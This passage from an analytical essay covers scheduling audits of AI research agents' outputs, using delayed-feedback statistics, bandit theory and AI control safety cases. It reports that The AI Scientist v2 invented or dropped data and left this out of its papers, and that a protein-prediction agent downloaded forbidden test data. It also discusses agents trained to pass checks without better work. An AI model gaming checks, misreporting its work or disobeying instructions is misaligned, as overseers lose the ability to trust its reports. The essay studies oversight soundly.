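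If the laboratory can withdraw only the original output, the break-even life rises to about 20 weeks, because work built on that output in the first six weeks keeps doing harm. Waiting is therefore reasonable in more cases for a laboratory that records which outputs depend on which.

A late audit cannot prevent irreversible harm that happens before week six. For a flawed output with a useful life of 26 weeks, waiting prevents 5.6 more harm-weeks of ordinary harm than auditing at once, but an early audit has a 40% chance of preventing the irreversible harm. The early audit is therefore better if the expected irreversible harm exceeds 5.6/0.40 = 14 harm-weeks, for example a 1% chance of something 1,400 times as bad as a week of ordinary harm. It would still miss 60% of such flaws, so the laboratory may prefer a holding period in which nobody is allowed to rely on the output.

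### Dividing a week's hours

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar scheduling problem with drug factories. It makes both routine inspections and "for-cause" inspections, which follow when it learns of a problem (Kosmas and Ergun, 2023, *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities*). A research laboratory likewise has to divide its auditing hours among new outputs, older outputs whose late evidence has arrived, and alarms.

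Late evidence makes audits more sensitive and also helps the laboratory choose which older outputs to audit. Suppose replications fail for 60% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. Of the 200 outputs that reach six weeks of age each week, about 22 will have failed replication, and 2.4 of those, or 11%, will be flawed. At 80% sensitivity, auditing an output that failed replication has about a 9% chance of finding a flaw, compared with 0.8% for a random new output.

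The laboratory should still audit some new outputs, because some do most of their harm in the first six weeks. Also, if a new version of the agents made more mistakes, it would otherwise produce 1,200 outputs before the laboratory audited any of them. One reasonable division of the 60 hours follows.

| Use of the hours | Audits a week | Hours | What to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New outputs | 3 | 18 | Two that others will reuse soon or whose harm would be hard to undo, and one at random |
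| Outputs at least six weeks old | 5 | 30 | Four with bad late evidence that are still in use, and one at random |
| Reserve | 2 | 12 | Alarms, such as a report that a widely used test is broken |

If alarms arrive independently at an average of one a week and each takes one audit, more than two will arrive in about 8% of weeks. On average, alarms will use 0.9 of the two audits held in reserve each week. The laboratory can use the rest for older outputs, which are easy to audit at short notice because their evidence is already available.

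Kosmas and Ergun also give a rule for when to inspect a particular factory. In their model, the inspector gains something for each period a factory operates and incurs a penalty if it breaks down or closes unexpectedly. They prove that the inspector can find the best date by considering, in each period, only whether to inspect now or wait one more period.

That shortcut would mislead the laboratory in the running example, where sensitivity jumps at week six. For an output with a 26-week life, auditing now averts 10.4 harm-weeks and auditing next week averts 10.0, so a laboratory using the shortcut would always audit now, even though an audit at week six averts 16. The laboratory has to compare auditing now with auditing on the date when it expects the evidence. An early indicator, an easily obtained signal that predicts the late evidence, could bring that date forward.

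### Records that make a later audit possible

By week six the laboratory may have changed the code, overwritten the data and replaced the model behind the agent. A late audit is possible only if someone saved the original versions when the agent finished.

Dong lists three things a scientist would ask an auditor to check: the code, whether the reported result follows from it, and the data the analysis started from. The first check requires the exact version of the code. The second usually means running the code again, so the laboratory also has to save the software versions, the settings and the random seeds (the numbers that make a random process repeatable). The third requires the original data, including anything the agent downloaded, since a web page may have changed.

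Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much code and logs help in detecting faults. They collected 200 AI-produced projects for each of four faults, such as letting test data into training or reporting only the best of many runs. Half of each set had the fault, which the researchers had sometimes inserted themselves. A language model that saw only the final paper flagged 47.0% of the faulty projects and 44.3% of the others, little better than guessing. When it also saw the code and logs, it flagged 78.3% of the faulty projects and 30.0% of the others. If only 2% of projects were faulty, that improvement would raise the share of flagged projects that were faulty from 2% to 5%, so the laboratory would still need its experts.

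Another of their experiments shows why the laboratory should save the data too. They made 20% or 30% of the test answers in a dataset wrong, then gave it to The AI Scientist v2, a system that takes a research project from idea to paper. No sound method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively, but three of the 20 runs reported 100%. In those runs, among others, the system had used only part of the supplied data or had invented its own, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. Someone who read only such a paper would have seen a high score with no obvious explanation.

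Keeping every file is not enough if auditors can't find the relevant one. Queen and colleagues gave AI auditors the complete working folder of an ordinary coding agent and its report, from which they had removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. All three auditors missed the omission, although the evidence was in the folder, scattered across separate experiments. In another system's records, three of six auditors failed to notice that someone had raised a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the summary only pointed to the file containing the true number.

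Each claim in a report should therefore link to the run that produced it, though links don't prevent mistakes. XCIENTIST keeps such links, but Wang and colleagues still found an unresolved mismatch between a claim and its evidence in 3.6% to 16.7% of cases, depending on the task and the kind of check.

The laboratory should also save predictions that the agent made before seeing the results. For the training method, the agent might write that deception should fall by at least a quarter on a second model, and that a smaller fall would count against its conclusion. Without such a prediction, an author can explain away a failed replication by saying that the method was meant only for the first model. A written prediction also protects sound work, because an auditor who knows that a replication failed may blame some harmless oddity in the original experiment, and the prediction makes it easier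 to check whether the two results conflict.

### Checks inside a long project

Some projects run for weeks before producing a finished output, and a mistake in the first week can ruin everything that follows. Carl and Zochi, two AI research assistants that Luo and colleagues describe, need human approval before the experiments, before the write-up and after it.

Queen and colleagues describe how working in stages can limit the damage when something goes wrong. During a protein-prediction project, their system downloaded test data although they had told it not to. An audit agent discovered this and identified the round in which it happened. They restored the version saved at the end of round five, blocked the relevant web addresses and continued from round six. If they had kept only the final report and code, they would probably have had to start again.

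*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) bears on how far apart checks should be. It studies a process with many steps in which people learn only whether the final result passed or failed, and want to know whether a particular early step tends to go wrong. Each later step makes a good start harder to tell from a bad one. For example, polishing factory parts makes good and mediocre ones look more alike.

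Let Δ² measure how different the work looks immediately after the step, depending on whether the step was good or bad. (It is a chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two possibilities.) If each later step preserves at most a fraction *η* of that difference, then after *d* steps at most *η*ᵈΔ² is left. To tell the two possibilities apart, one needs at least

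*n* = (1 − *ε*)² / (*η*ᵈΔ²)

independent runs of the process, where *ε* is the total probability of error that one accepts (the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss). The number grows exponentially with *d*.

A check partway through shortens *d*, because the information only has to last until the next check. The step with the longest wait needs the most runs, so the largest gap between checks determines how much data the whole process requires. If information fades equally at every step, spacing the checks evenly makes the largest gap as small as possible. The table shows this for a 20-step project, assuming *η* = 0.8, Δ² = 0.2 and *ε* = 0.1.

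| Checks before the final result | Largest gap | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 steps | 352 |
| After steps 2, 4 and 6 | 14 steps | 93 |
| After steps 5, 10 and 15 | 5 steps | 13 |

Each check adds time to every run, so more checks are not always better. If the final check takes six hours and each intermediate check takes two, the total for this project is lowest with four evenly spaced checks, at 140 hours. It is 168 hours with nine checks and more than 2,100 with none.

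In Emadi's simulations of a 20-step process with three checks, spacing the checks evenly gave a worst-case error 40% to 47% lower than placing them early, late or at random. When some steps lose more information than others, the best method is to start at the beginning and place each check as late as the data allow. This puts checks closer together where information is lost fastest. In a study of deception, that might be the step where an agent averages thousands of conversations into a single score.

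The theory only partly fits research. It requires many independent runs of the same process, which a laboratory has if its agents follow one procedure 200 times a week, but not if it runs one unusual project. Repeating a project from the same starting point helps less than it seems to, because the repeats share any early mistake. Emadi calculates that if the outcomes of these repeats have a correlation of 0.2, even 500 of them are worth no more than 5 independent ones.

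The theory also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state of the work, and that later steps proceed the same way whether or not an earlier one went wrong. But research agents often return to old files, so a bug in a dataset can reappear ten steps later with its full effect. They may also notice a strange result and change their plan. The final result in the model is only a pass or a fail, while a failed replication often contains clues about the cause.

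The formula's limit applies to inferences from final results. An expert who reads the code and sees the bug needs only one run, so the theory is more useful for deciding where to collect intermediate verdicts across many similar projects than for deciding when an expert should read a particular project.

For a single project, it makes sense to audit just before a step that would be expensive to repeat. The laboratory could divide a six-hour audit into two hours on the test questions, two on the first results and two on the conclusion. The same expert should do all three parts, because three experts might each spend their two hours working out what the project is about.

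### Fixed dates or surprise inspections

A laboratory must also decide whether to announce its audits in advance. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) analyses this choice for a regulator and a firm. The quality of the firm's product changes over time, partly by chance and partly through effort the regulator can't see. An inspection reveals the current quality to everyone, and the firm benefits from a good reputation.

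If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals. Right after an inspection it knows the quality, so it would learn little from another. Its uncertainty then grows, and it should inspect again once the information is worth the cost of an inspection. A random schedule would waste some inspections by holding them too soon after the last one.

If the regulator mainly wants to encourage effort, it needs fewer inspections when the firm can't predict them. A firm that knows the date can relax after one inspection and tidy up before the next. Suppose the effect of today's effort on quality fades at a rate of 10% a week, and the firm works hard only if it expects at least half of that effect to remain at the next inspection. With fixed dates, the regulator has to inspect about every seven weeks, because the firm must have enough incentive to work hard even on the day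 after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. If inspections are equally likely at any moment, one every ten weeks on average is enough.

When both aims matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. After an inspection, the firm gets a "holiday" from inspection for a fixed period. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others in a pool. It then picks firms from the pool at random, regardless of how long each has been waiting.

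This model fits the teams and agents that produce outputs better than the outputs themselves, because a finished output doesn't change. The quality of an agent's work may change suddenly when the laboratory updates the underlying model, so a scheduled review after every update would provide information when the laboratory knows least. Surprise audits make more sense for human staff, who could neglect their records between reviews. They probably wouldn't motivate an AI system in the same way, for the reasons given in the discussion of penalties.

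The conclusions also assume that the regulator keeps to its policy and that inspections always reveal the truth. An audit with 40% sensitivity gives less information and a weaker incentive, so the laboratory would need more audits. Surprise is also not always the best way to encourage good behaviour. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find in *Relational enforcement* that when an agent can report its own violations, predictable, periodic inspections can achieve the highest possible compliance, with inspections suspended while the agent admits to a problem. A laboratory could similarly let a team postpone a review if the team has reported a fault and is repairing it.

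### When waiting becomes an excuse

A practical objection to late audits is that they may never happen. More evidence might always arrive next month, so people can argue for waiting as easily in week twelve as in week one. Meanwhile, new outputs keep coming and seem more urgent than a report from last quarter.

The FDA's experience is a warning about relying on a risk score to schedule audits. US law used to require an inspection of each drug factory at least every two years, but the agency had too few resources to keep up. In 2005 it began using a risk score to choose factories, and in 2012 Congress removed the fixed interval, which left the timing to the score. The score includes the time since the last inspection, so it can bring a neglected factory to the top of the list, but it doesn't guarantee an inspection by any particular date. Kosmas and Ergun cite research on generic drug makers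 which found that more frequent inspections reduced recalls most at factories previously inspected less than once every two years.

The break-even rule can account for this risk. For an output with a 26-week useful life, a late audit averts 16 harm-weeks if it takes place, compared with 10.4 for an audit on arrival. The laboratory should therefore audit at once if the chance that the late audit will take place is below 10.4/16, or 65%. This threshold is higher for shorter useful lives. At 15 weeks, a late audit averts 7.2 harm-weeks, compared with 6 for an early one, so the threshold is 83%.

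A laboratory can check this figure by comparing how many late audits were due with how many its experts completed. If urgent work displaced two of the five weekly audits of older outputs, only 60% would take place, and the laboratory would miss 104 in a year. It would then do better to audit on arrival, even for outputs that stay in use for half a year.

To prevent this, when the agent finishes its work, the laboratory can choose which output to audit, who will audit it and when, and reserve the auditor's hours. Kosmas and Ergun include a final inspection date in their model even though the law no longer sets one. The laboratory could likewise set a deadline for each audit, and require people to stop relying on any output whose audit is overdue.

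## Learning where to audit from verdicts that arrive late

After a few months of audits, it makes sense for the laboratory to audit more of whatever type of research has failed most often, but its past verdicts can be misleading. New outputs look better than they are because their flaws have had little time to surface. Most verdicts are on outputs that somebody chose to examine, and some are on work by models that the laboratory has already replaced.

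### Pending verdicts look like good news

In the running example, late evidence about every output arrives after exactly six weeks. Suppose instead that flaws come to light gradually, half of them within three weeks. The agents finish 60 outputs of a new type, and three weeks later three of them have proved flawed. That looks like a flaw rate of 5%. But if only half of the flaws have surfaced, the best estimate is

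3 / (60 × 0.5) = 10%.

Statisticians call the other 57 outputs *censored*, because nobody has watched them for long enough to know whether a flaw will appear.

Advertisers have the same problem with sales. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites data from the advertising company Criteo, where only 35% of purchases and similar responses came within an hour of the advertisement and about 13% came more than two weeks after it. In the meantime, an advertiser can't tell whether a customer has decided not to buy or just hasn't bought yet.

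Their correction weights each past choice by the chance that its outcome would have appeared by now. Suppose 20 of the laboratory's outputs are one week old, 20 are three weeks old and 20 are six weeks old, and that 10%, 50% and 90% of flaws surface by those ages. The 60 outputs then count as 2 + 10 + 18 = 30, so three known flaws again give an estimated flaw rate of 10%.

Leaving out the pending outputs would be even worse than counting them as sound. If only flaws generate reports, the remaining outputs are all flawed, so every type of research appears to have a flaw rate of 100%. For this reason, Vernade and colleagues reject one standard method of handling delayed feedback.

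The correction removes a bias but doesn't recover the missing information. If three flaws have been found among 60 outputs and half of all flaws are still hidden, a 95% confidence interval for the flaw rate runs from about 2% to 28%. A laboratory that stops following its outputs at a certain age never gets some of the missing information. If only half of the flaws surface before then, the laboratory needs roughly twice as many outputs to tell two low flaw rates apart.

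### When nobody knows how long flaws stay hidden

To apply the correction, the laboratory has to know what share of flaws has surfaced. Vernade and colleagues assume that this share is known from past data and is the same for every option. If the laboratory knew only that this share was between 25% and 75%, the three flaws could mean a flaw rate anywhere from 7% to 20%, even before allowing for chance.

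The share of flaws that surface early probably also differs between types of research. Suppose 1% of crisp outputs and 3% of fuzzy ones are flawed, but 90% of the crisp flaws surface within six weeks and only 20% of the fuzzy ones. After six weeks, the laboratory would know of flaws in 0.9% of its crisp outputs and 0.6% of its fuzzy ones, and would send its auditors to the crisp outputs even though the fuzzy ones are flawed more often.

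*Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) studies this situation and describes its extreme case, in which an outcome that always happens but never becomes visible produces the same data as one that never happens. A type of research in which every output has a permanently hidden flaw would therefore have the same record as one with no flaws.

Manegueu and colleagues address this problem by assuming a limit on how slowly outcomes appear. After *m* rounds, the share still outstanding must be less than *m*^(−*α*), where *α* is a number that someone has to supply. If rounds are weeks and *α* is 1/2, up to 41% of flaws could still be hidden after six weeks and 20% after half a year. The method adds an allowance for hidden outcomes to the usual margin for chance, so it doesn't give up too early on an option whose results are slow to appear. Unfortunately,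 they also find that, in general, a learner with a limited number of rounds needs to know *α* in advance.

Some flaws may never surface, however long a laboratory waits. If the laboratory estimates its delays only from flaws that eventually surfaced, the correction does not account for those that never will. If a quarter of all flaws never surfaced, the true rate in the example would be 13%.

Bias can arise even when sound outputs get verdicts too. Suppose half of the flawed outputs get a verdict within a week, because their code crashes when someone reuses it, but only a tenth of the sound ones do. After a week, 9% of the verdicts would be bad even though only 2% of outputs are flawed. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) show in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* that missing verdicts do limited damage if the delay has nothing to do with the outcome.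 Losing half of them at random means that learning takes about twice as long. But if the delay depends on the outcome, the learner may have to wait for almost all of the verdicts. For example, if two types of research differ by 2 percentage points in their flaw rates and 5% of the verdicts on each type are missing, the missing verdicts could reverse which type appears to have the higher flaw rate.

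*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) qualifies this conclusion. In Han's method, the loss caused by delay depends on how long verdicts take for the inferior options, and the learner doesn't need any verdicts on the best one.

### Verdicts exist where someone looked

Suppose two types of research both have a flaw rate of 5%, but the laboratory audits eight outputs of the first type each week and only two of the second. Over a year, experts who catch 40% of flaws will find about eight in the first type and two in the second. Judged by these totals, the first type looks four times as bad, and the laboratory may audit it even more. Dividing by the number of audits corrects this, and inverse-probability weighting does the same for individual outputs as long as a random floor gives each one some chance of selection.

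Neither remedy works for late evidence that arrives through use, because nobody knows the chance that a given output will be used. People replicate results that interest them and build on results they need. If use exposes 60% of the flaws in popular outputs and 5% of the flaws in neglected ones, the popular outputs will appear twelve times as likely to be flawed, even if both groups are flawed at the same rate.

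The laboratory's decisions can also prevent a verdict from arriving. In the running example, a year of random audits produces about 55 flags, of which only four are correct. If the laboratory withdraws all 55 outputs, nobody will use or replicate them, and the 51 false alarms will stay recorded as flaws.

A safeguard that takes little work is to replicate some flagged outputs anyway. Suppose, as before, that replications fail for 60% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. If the laboratory replicated 14 of the 55 flagged outputs, chosen at random, about 12 of the replications would succeed, which would be enough to show that most of the flags were wrong.

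### Verdicts on models that the laboratory has replaced

If late evidence takes *D* weeks to arrive and the laboratory replaces the model behind its agents every *L* weeks, the share of incoming evidence that concerns the current model is 1 − *D*/*L*. With a delay of six weeks, this share is 77% if each model lasts 26 weeks, 50% if it lasts twelve and 25% if it lasts eight. If the laboratory changes models at least every six weeks, all the late evidence is about models it no longer uses.

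Whether an old verdict still matters for a new model depends on what caused the flaw. If an output failed because its test questions didn't measure deception, the verdict still applies to a new model that uses the same questions. If it failed because the old model tended to misread one file format, the verdict may no longer apply, since the new model may not have that problem. A laboratory that records only "flawed" can't tell these cases apart later, so it should also record the cause.

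### Choosing among four types of research

The laboratory has to decide where to audit while it is still learning where the flaws are. Mathematicians call this a *bandit problem*, after "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. A gambler repeatedly chooses among several machines with unknown payoffs and sees only the result of the machine just played. Trying each machine costs money, but a gambler who settles on one too early may miss a better one.

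Here the machines are types of research, say experiment code, tests of model behaviour, data analysis and interpretation of results. An audit earns a reward of 1 if it finds a real flaw and 0 otherwise. The reward is known only six weeks later, when evidence shows whether the flag was right, and by then the experts have done another 60 audits. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the total reward from always choosing the best single option minus the learner's total reward.

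If each type's flaw rate stays the same, the delay turns out to be fairly harmless. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, prove that it only adds to the regret. Their method puts the verdicts on each option in a queue and passes them to an ordinary learning algorithm whenever it asks for one. Because the verdicts on an option are interchangeable, their order doesn't matter. The extra regret is at most the sum, over the inferior options, of

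gap in payoff × largest number of outstanding verdicts.

Suppose there are four equally common types of output, and flaws occur in 5% of one type and 1% of each of the others, for an average of 2%. At 40% sensitivity, an audit finds a flaw 2% of the time in the worst type and 0.4% of the time in the others, a gap of 0.016. If the 60 outstanding verdicts are spread evenly, 45 of them concern the other three types, so the delay causes auditors to miss at most 45 × 0.016, or about 0.7, additional flaws. The proof requires delays that don't depend on outcomes, so it doesn't apply when only flaws generate reports.

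If the payoffs can shift over time in any way at all, which theorists call the *adversarial* case, the result changes and delay multiplies the regret. This case is relevant even if nobody is working against the laboratory, since a new model could change all four flaw rates at once. Here Joulani and colleagues run many copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, and each copy waits for its own verdict before choosing again. With a delay of 60 audits, the laboratory would need 61 copies, and each would choose only four or five times in half a year.

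Later methods do better. With *K* options, *T* rounds and a fixed delay of *d* rounds, the best achievable regret in the adversarial case grows like

√((*K* + *d*)*T*),

according to Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*. For four types of research, 260 audits (half a year's work) and a delay of 60 audits, this is √(64 × 260), or about 129. Without the delay it would be √(4 × 260), or about 32. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms, so they are useful mainly for comparison.

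A regret of 129 over 260 audits is about 0.5 per audit, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1, so the formula guarantees almost nothing after half a year. To bring the regret per audit down to 0.1, the laboratory would need 6,400 audits, or more than twelve years. Without the delay, it would need 400 audits, or 40 weeks.

The laboratory will not necessarily miss 129 flaws. In the example with fixed flaw rates, even using all 260 audits on one of the better types would find only about four fewer flaws than using them all on the worst. The practical obstacle is that flaws are rare. After half a year, verdicts have arrived for 200 audits, or 50 for each type if the laboratory divides them equally. There is a 36% chance that the 50 audits of the worst type have found no flaws.

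The delay should also affect how the laboratory tries out different types of audit. A common algorithm called UCB always picks the option that looks most promising after a generous allowance for uncertainty. This works very well without delay. With delay, UCB may spend 60 audits on one type before the first verdict lowers that type's estimate, then do the same with the next. Lancewicki and colleagues prove that its regret can reach about *K* × *d*, compared with about *d* for a method that samples all remaining options equally and drops one only when it is clearly inferior. To get 20 verdicts on each of four types, equal sampling takes about 20 × 4 + 60 = 140 audits, whereas UCB may need 4 × (20 + 60) = 320. The laboratory should therefore start by dividing its audits equally and be slow to change that division.

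Even these results compare the learner with one fixed choice. If the worst type of research changes when the model does, it would be better to compare the learner with a strategy that also changes. In 2023, Esposito and colleagues wrote that no algorithm yet had a guarantee against such a strategy under delayed feedback.

### Early indicators

A laboratory can learn faster if it has an early indicator of what the late evidence will show. For the report on the training method that reduces deception, the indicator could be the result of automatically rerunning the experiment with new random seeds. It would have five possible values: the same effect, a weaker effect, no effect, the opposite effect, or a crash.

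Esposito and colleagues study when such a signal helps. In their model, the learner chooses an option, immediately sees one of *S* values, and later sees an outcome that depends only on that value. If the relation between value and outcome is stable, regret grows like √((*K* + min(*S*, *d*))*T*). With five values, the laboratory's figure would fall from 129 to √(9 × 260), or about 48.

Half a year is too short to benefit from this, however, because the laboratory must first learn what each value means from verdicts that arrive as late as any others. In the fixed-delay version of the method, the learner stops waiting for outcomes after a given value only when it has seen *d* outcomes for that value. That means 60 verdicts for each of the five values, or 300 in all, while the laboratory does only 260 audits in half a year. Esposito and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable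 in the worst case, and for the laboratory it comes to about 126, again ignoring constants. The indicator's full advantage would appear only after about 3,700 audits, or seven years.

The laboratory can get around this if a computer can calculate the indicator for every output. In the running example, late evidence arrives for all 200 outputs a week, including those no expert has audited. Eight weeks after introducing the automatic reruns, the laboratory would have about 400 outputs with both a rerun and late evidence. Only about eight of these would be flawed, so the laboratory would still need months to learn which rerun results are bad signs, but that is much faster than relying on audits.

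Old verdicts can also help. In Esposito and colleagues' stable case, the link between options and indicator values may change in any way, as long as each value still means the same thing. For example, a new model might crash in reruns twice as often as the old one. If a crash is as bad a sign as it was before, the laboratory can still use verdicts on the old model's outputs to interpret the new model's crashes.

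The indicator should have only a few values. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with three values and delays of 50 to 200 rounds, a learner that used the indicator did much better than one that ignored it. In another experiment, the advantage shrank as the number of values rose from 4 to 12. With 14 values and a delay of only 4 rounds, using the indicator was worse than ignoring it. A laboratory with limited data would learn more easily from five broad grades than from a score out of 100.

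### When a good indicator goes bad

If the relation between indicator and outcome can shift adversarially, the indicator doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee, and the laboratory's figure goes back to 129. Medicine has a well-known example of a misleading indicator. Doctors used to give heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. But in a large trial in the late 1980s, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

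Training research agents to satisfy an indicator could have a similar effect. Suppose 90% of outputs pass an automatic check, and 1% of those that pass are flawed, compared with 11% of those that fail. This gives the usual overall flaw rate of 2%. The laboratory then rewards its agents for passing. If they learn to pass every time without making better outputs, the flaw rate stays at 2%, but a laboratory that still assumes 1% of passing outputs are flawed will underestimate it. If training does remove half of the flaws from outputs that used to fail, the true rate falls to about 1.5%, and the estimate of 1% is still too low. The first delayed evidence about the change arrives six weeks later.

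Training doesn't always do this. The adversarial result describes the worst possible sequence of changes, and agents may learn to pass a check by doing better work, especially if the check is close to what the laboratory cares about. Still, the laboratory would be wise to keep some indicators out of training. It can also recheck the relation after each model update by comparing the flaw rate among passing outputs before and after the update.

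Predictions by AI models are another possible indicator. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. A laboratory could likewise ask a model to predict whether an output will replicate. The benchmark study offers only limited support for this, because many conclusions in safety research can't be settled by a clear score. A forecasting model may also share blind spots with the agents whose work it evaluates.

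### Keeping a record of late verdicts

Chan and colleagues propose a procedure that would supply much of the missing data, which they call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. A company would take random samples of AI-produced work, such as code changes, analyses of experimental data and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each item, it would record

- whether a human reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI assisted;
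- what defects it had and how severe they were;
- whether the defects came to light during review, between review and production, or in production.

The company would then report, for each level of severity, the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find. "Defect" is broader than "flaw" here because it includes security holes and wrong settings that may not change a conclusion.

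The laboratory needs the times to discovery to correct for censoring, but a batch that is too recent will make them look too short. Suppose the laboratory follows one batch of outputs and knows of 6 flaws by week three, 9 by week six and 12 by week 26. At week six, it would calculate that two thirds of the flaws had surfaced by week three. At week 26, it would calculate that only half had. If it used the earlier figure for its 60 new outputs, it would estimate a flaw rate of 7.5% instead of 10%. It should therefore calculate delays from batches old enough for few new flaws to appear, and update them as those batches age.

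Separating the figures by severity can also change the conclusion. Suppose 80% of minor defects but only 20% of serious ones surface within six weeks, and the laboratory knows of ten minor defects and two serious ones. Serious defects make up 17% of the known defects. Correcting for those that have not yet surfaced gives about 12.5 minor and 10 serious defects, so the serious share is 44%.

The laboratory should also record which model produced the output and how likely the output was to be selected for audit. Chan and colleagues likewise want companies to log the model when an AI system has interfered with research. Outputs without a verdict should go in a separate "pending" category, with the date of the last check, so that nobody later counts them as sound.

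A record of which outputs depend on which is useful here too, because without one the laboratory may learn that something went wrong but not which output was responsible. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that an algorithm can still learn to choose well when it receives only the total of the rewards arriving in each round, without being told which choices produced them. The algorithm keeps to one option for long stretches, so that most of the rewards arriving in a stretch come from that option, and it needs the average delay as an input. With a delay of six weeks, such stretches could last for months, so keeping a record of dependencies is much easier.

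Chan and colleagues rate retrospectives as the most laborious of their measures for tracking how automation affects oversight, and they warn that reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper. Existing checks may also be better at catching human errors than AI errors, which would make AI-produced work look better than it is.

Bodkin and colleagues object instead that these figures lag behind events and come with no threshold at which a company has to act. A laboratory can set its own threshold before the figures arrive. For instance, it might decide to double the audits of any type of research whose corrected flaw rate exceeds 5%, and to go back to equal shares whenever it replaces the model.

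## Why late evidence weakens guarantees for high-stakes decisions

Late verdicts can keep the average quality of a laboratory's research under control, as long as no single mistake is disastrous. They offer much less protection to a decision that the laboratory has to get right the first time, such as whether to release a powerful model.

### When delay only adds exposure

In a low-stakes setting, the cost of delay is easy to calculate. If every flaw comes to light after the same delay and the laboratory then withdraws the output, the number of flawed outputs in use at any time is

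exposure = flaw rate × outputs per week × delay in weeks.

In the running example, this gives 24 flawed outputs. A twelve-week delay would double the number to 48, but it would level off there, because each week the laboratory would withdraw about four flawed outputs and add four new ones.

Correction also limits the damage from sudden changes. Suppose a new model raises the flaw rate from 2% to 10%, and the laboratory returns to the old model after six weeks, when late evidence reveals the problem. In those six weeks the agents complete 1,200 outputs, and 96 more of them are flawed than at the old rate. Over a year's 10,400 outputs, that adds less than one percentage point to the average flaw rate.

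This argument is strong because the laboratory doesn't have to catch any particular flaw in time, but late evidence must eventually reveal the flaws. If a fifth of them never surfaced, the number of hidden flaws would grow by about 42 every year.

### A safety case that depends on low stakes

A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might produce false results.

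In their plan, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a model that imitates human judges picks the winner. The winner gets the reward, and the hope is that honest arguments win. The company has to defend four claims:

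1. Training has taught the system to debate about as well as possible.
2. A system that debates this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below some limit, *ε*, while the company uses the system.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

To keep the error rate below *ε*, the developers continue to retrain the agent and hold debates about its work after deployment. Buhl and colleagues define *Z* as the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. To show that the remaining mistakes cannot add up to such an outcome, the developers estimate the chance that the agent takes *Z* bad actions in one session.

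For example, if the agent takes 500 actions in a session and 1% of them are mistakes, it makes five mistakes on average. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least 20 is less than one in a million, but the chance of at least five is 56% and the chance of at least one is over 99%. The 1% error rate is therefore reassuring if a disaster takes 20 mistakes, but not if a single mistake can cause one.

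Even the reassuring figure assumes that mistakes occur independently of each other, which an average error rate cannot establish. If a quarter of the sessions contained 20 mistakes each and the rest contained none, the average would still be five, but the chance of 20 mistakes in a given session would be 25%.

Buhl and colleagues also give a version of Christiano's bound for a system whose training leaves some errors uncorrected. The total loss grows no faster than

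ρ*k*√*T* + ρ*ε*′*T*,

where *ε*′ is the error rate that training achieves, and *T* (decisions), ρ (largest loss from one decision) and *k* (latency) are as before. Per decision, the first term shrinks as *T* grows, but the second stays at ρ*ε*′. If one decision can cost everything, ρ is so large that even a tiny *ε*′ gives no useful guarantee.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that two of the four claims therefore fail in a high-stakes setting. A low error rate isn't enough when one mistake can be disastrous, and retraining cannot keep the rate low if the disaster may happen first. They suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes any of them, which would solve only part of the problem. They also say the argument is not strong with current techniques, even for low stakes.

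They think some important work could be low-stakes, such as alignment research by early systems under careful conditions. But a false paper from a well-isolated data centre can still lead a company to release a dangerous model. They therefore propose a stricter check for finished papers, where the company uses a paper only if it survives several debates in a row.

### Twenty results behind one decision

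A random audit programme gives very little protection against any single flawed output. In the running example, such an output has a 5% chance of being audited, and an audit has a 40% chance of finding the flaw, so the programme has a 2% chance of catching it.

The laboratory can do better by auditing the outputs that matter most. A *load-bearing result* is an output whose failure would overturn a decision that rests on it. Suppose the decision to release a new model rests on 20 such results, including the report on the training method that reduces deception, and that each has a 2% chance of being flawed. If flaws are independent, the chance that at least one result is flawed is

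1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

Now suppose that experts audit all 20 on arrival and every one passes. Each pass lowers the chance of a flaw from 2% to about 1.34%, so the chance that at least one is flawed is still

1 − 0.9866²⁰ ≈ 24%.

These audits take 120 hours, or two weeks of the audit budget. Getting the risk below 1% would require ten clean audits of each result by experts who make their mistakes independently, which would take 20 weeks.

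Even if all 20 results were sound, experts with a 10% false-alarm rate would pass all of them only 12% of the time and would flag two on average. A laboratory that cancelled the release after any flag would therefore cancel most well-founded releases. If it instead got used to explaining flags away, it would lose much of the protection that the audits provide.

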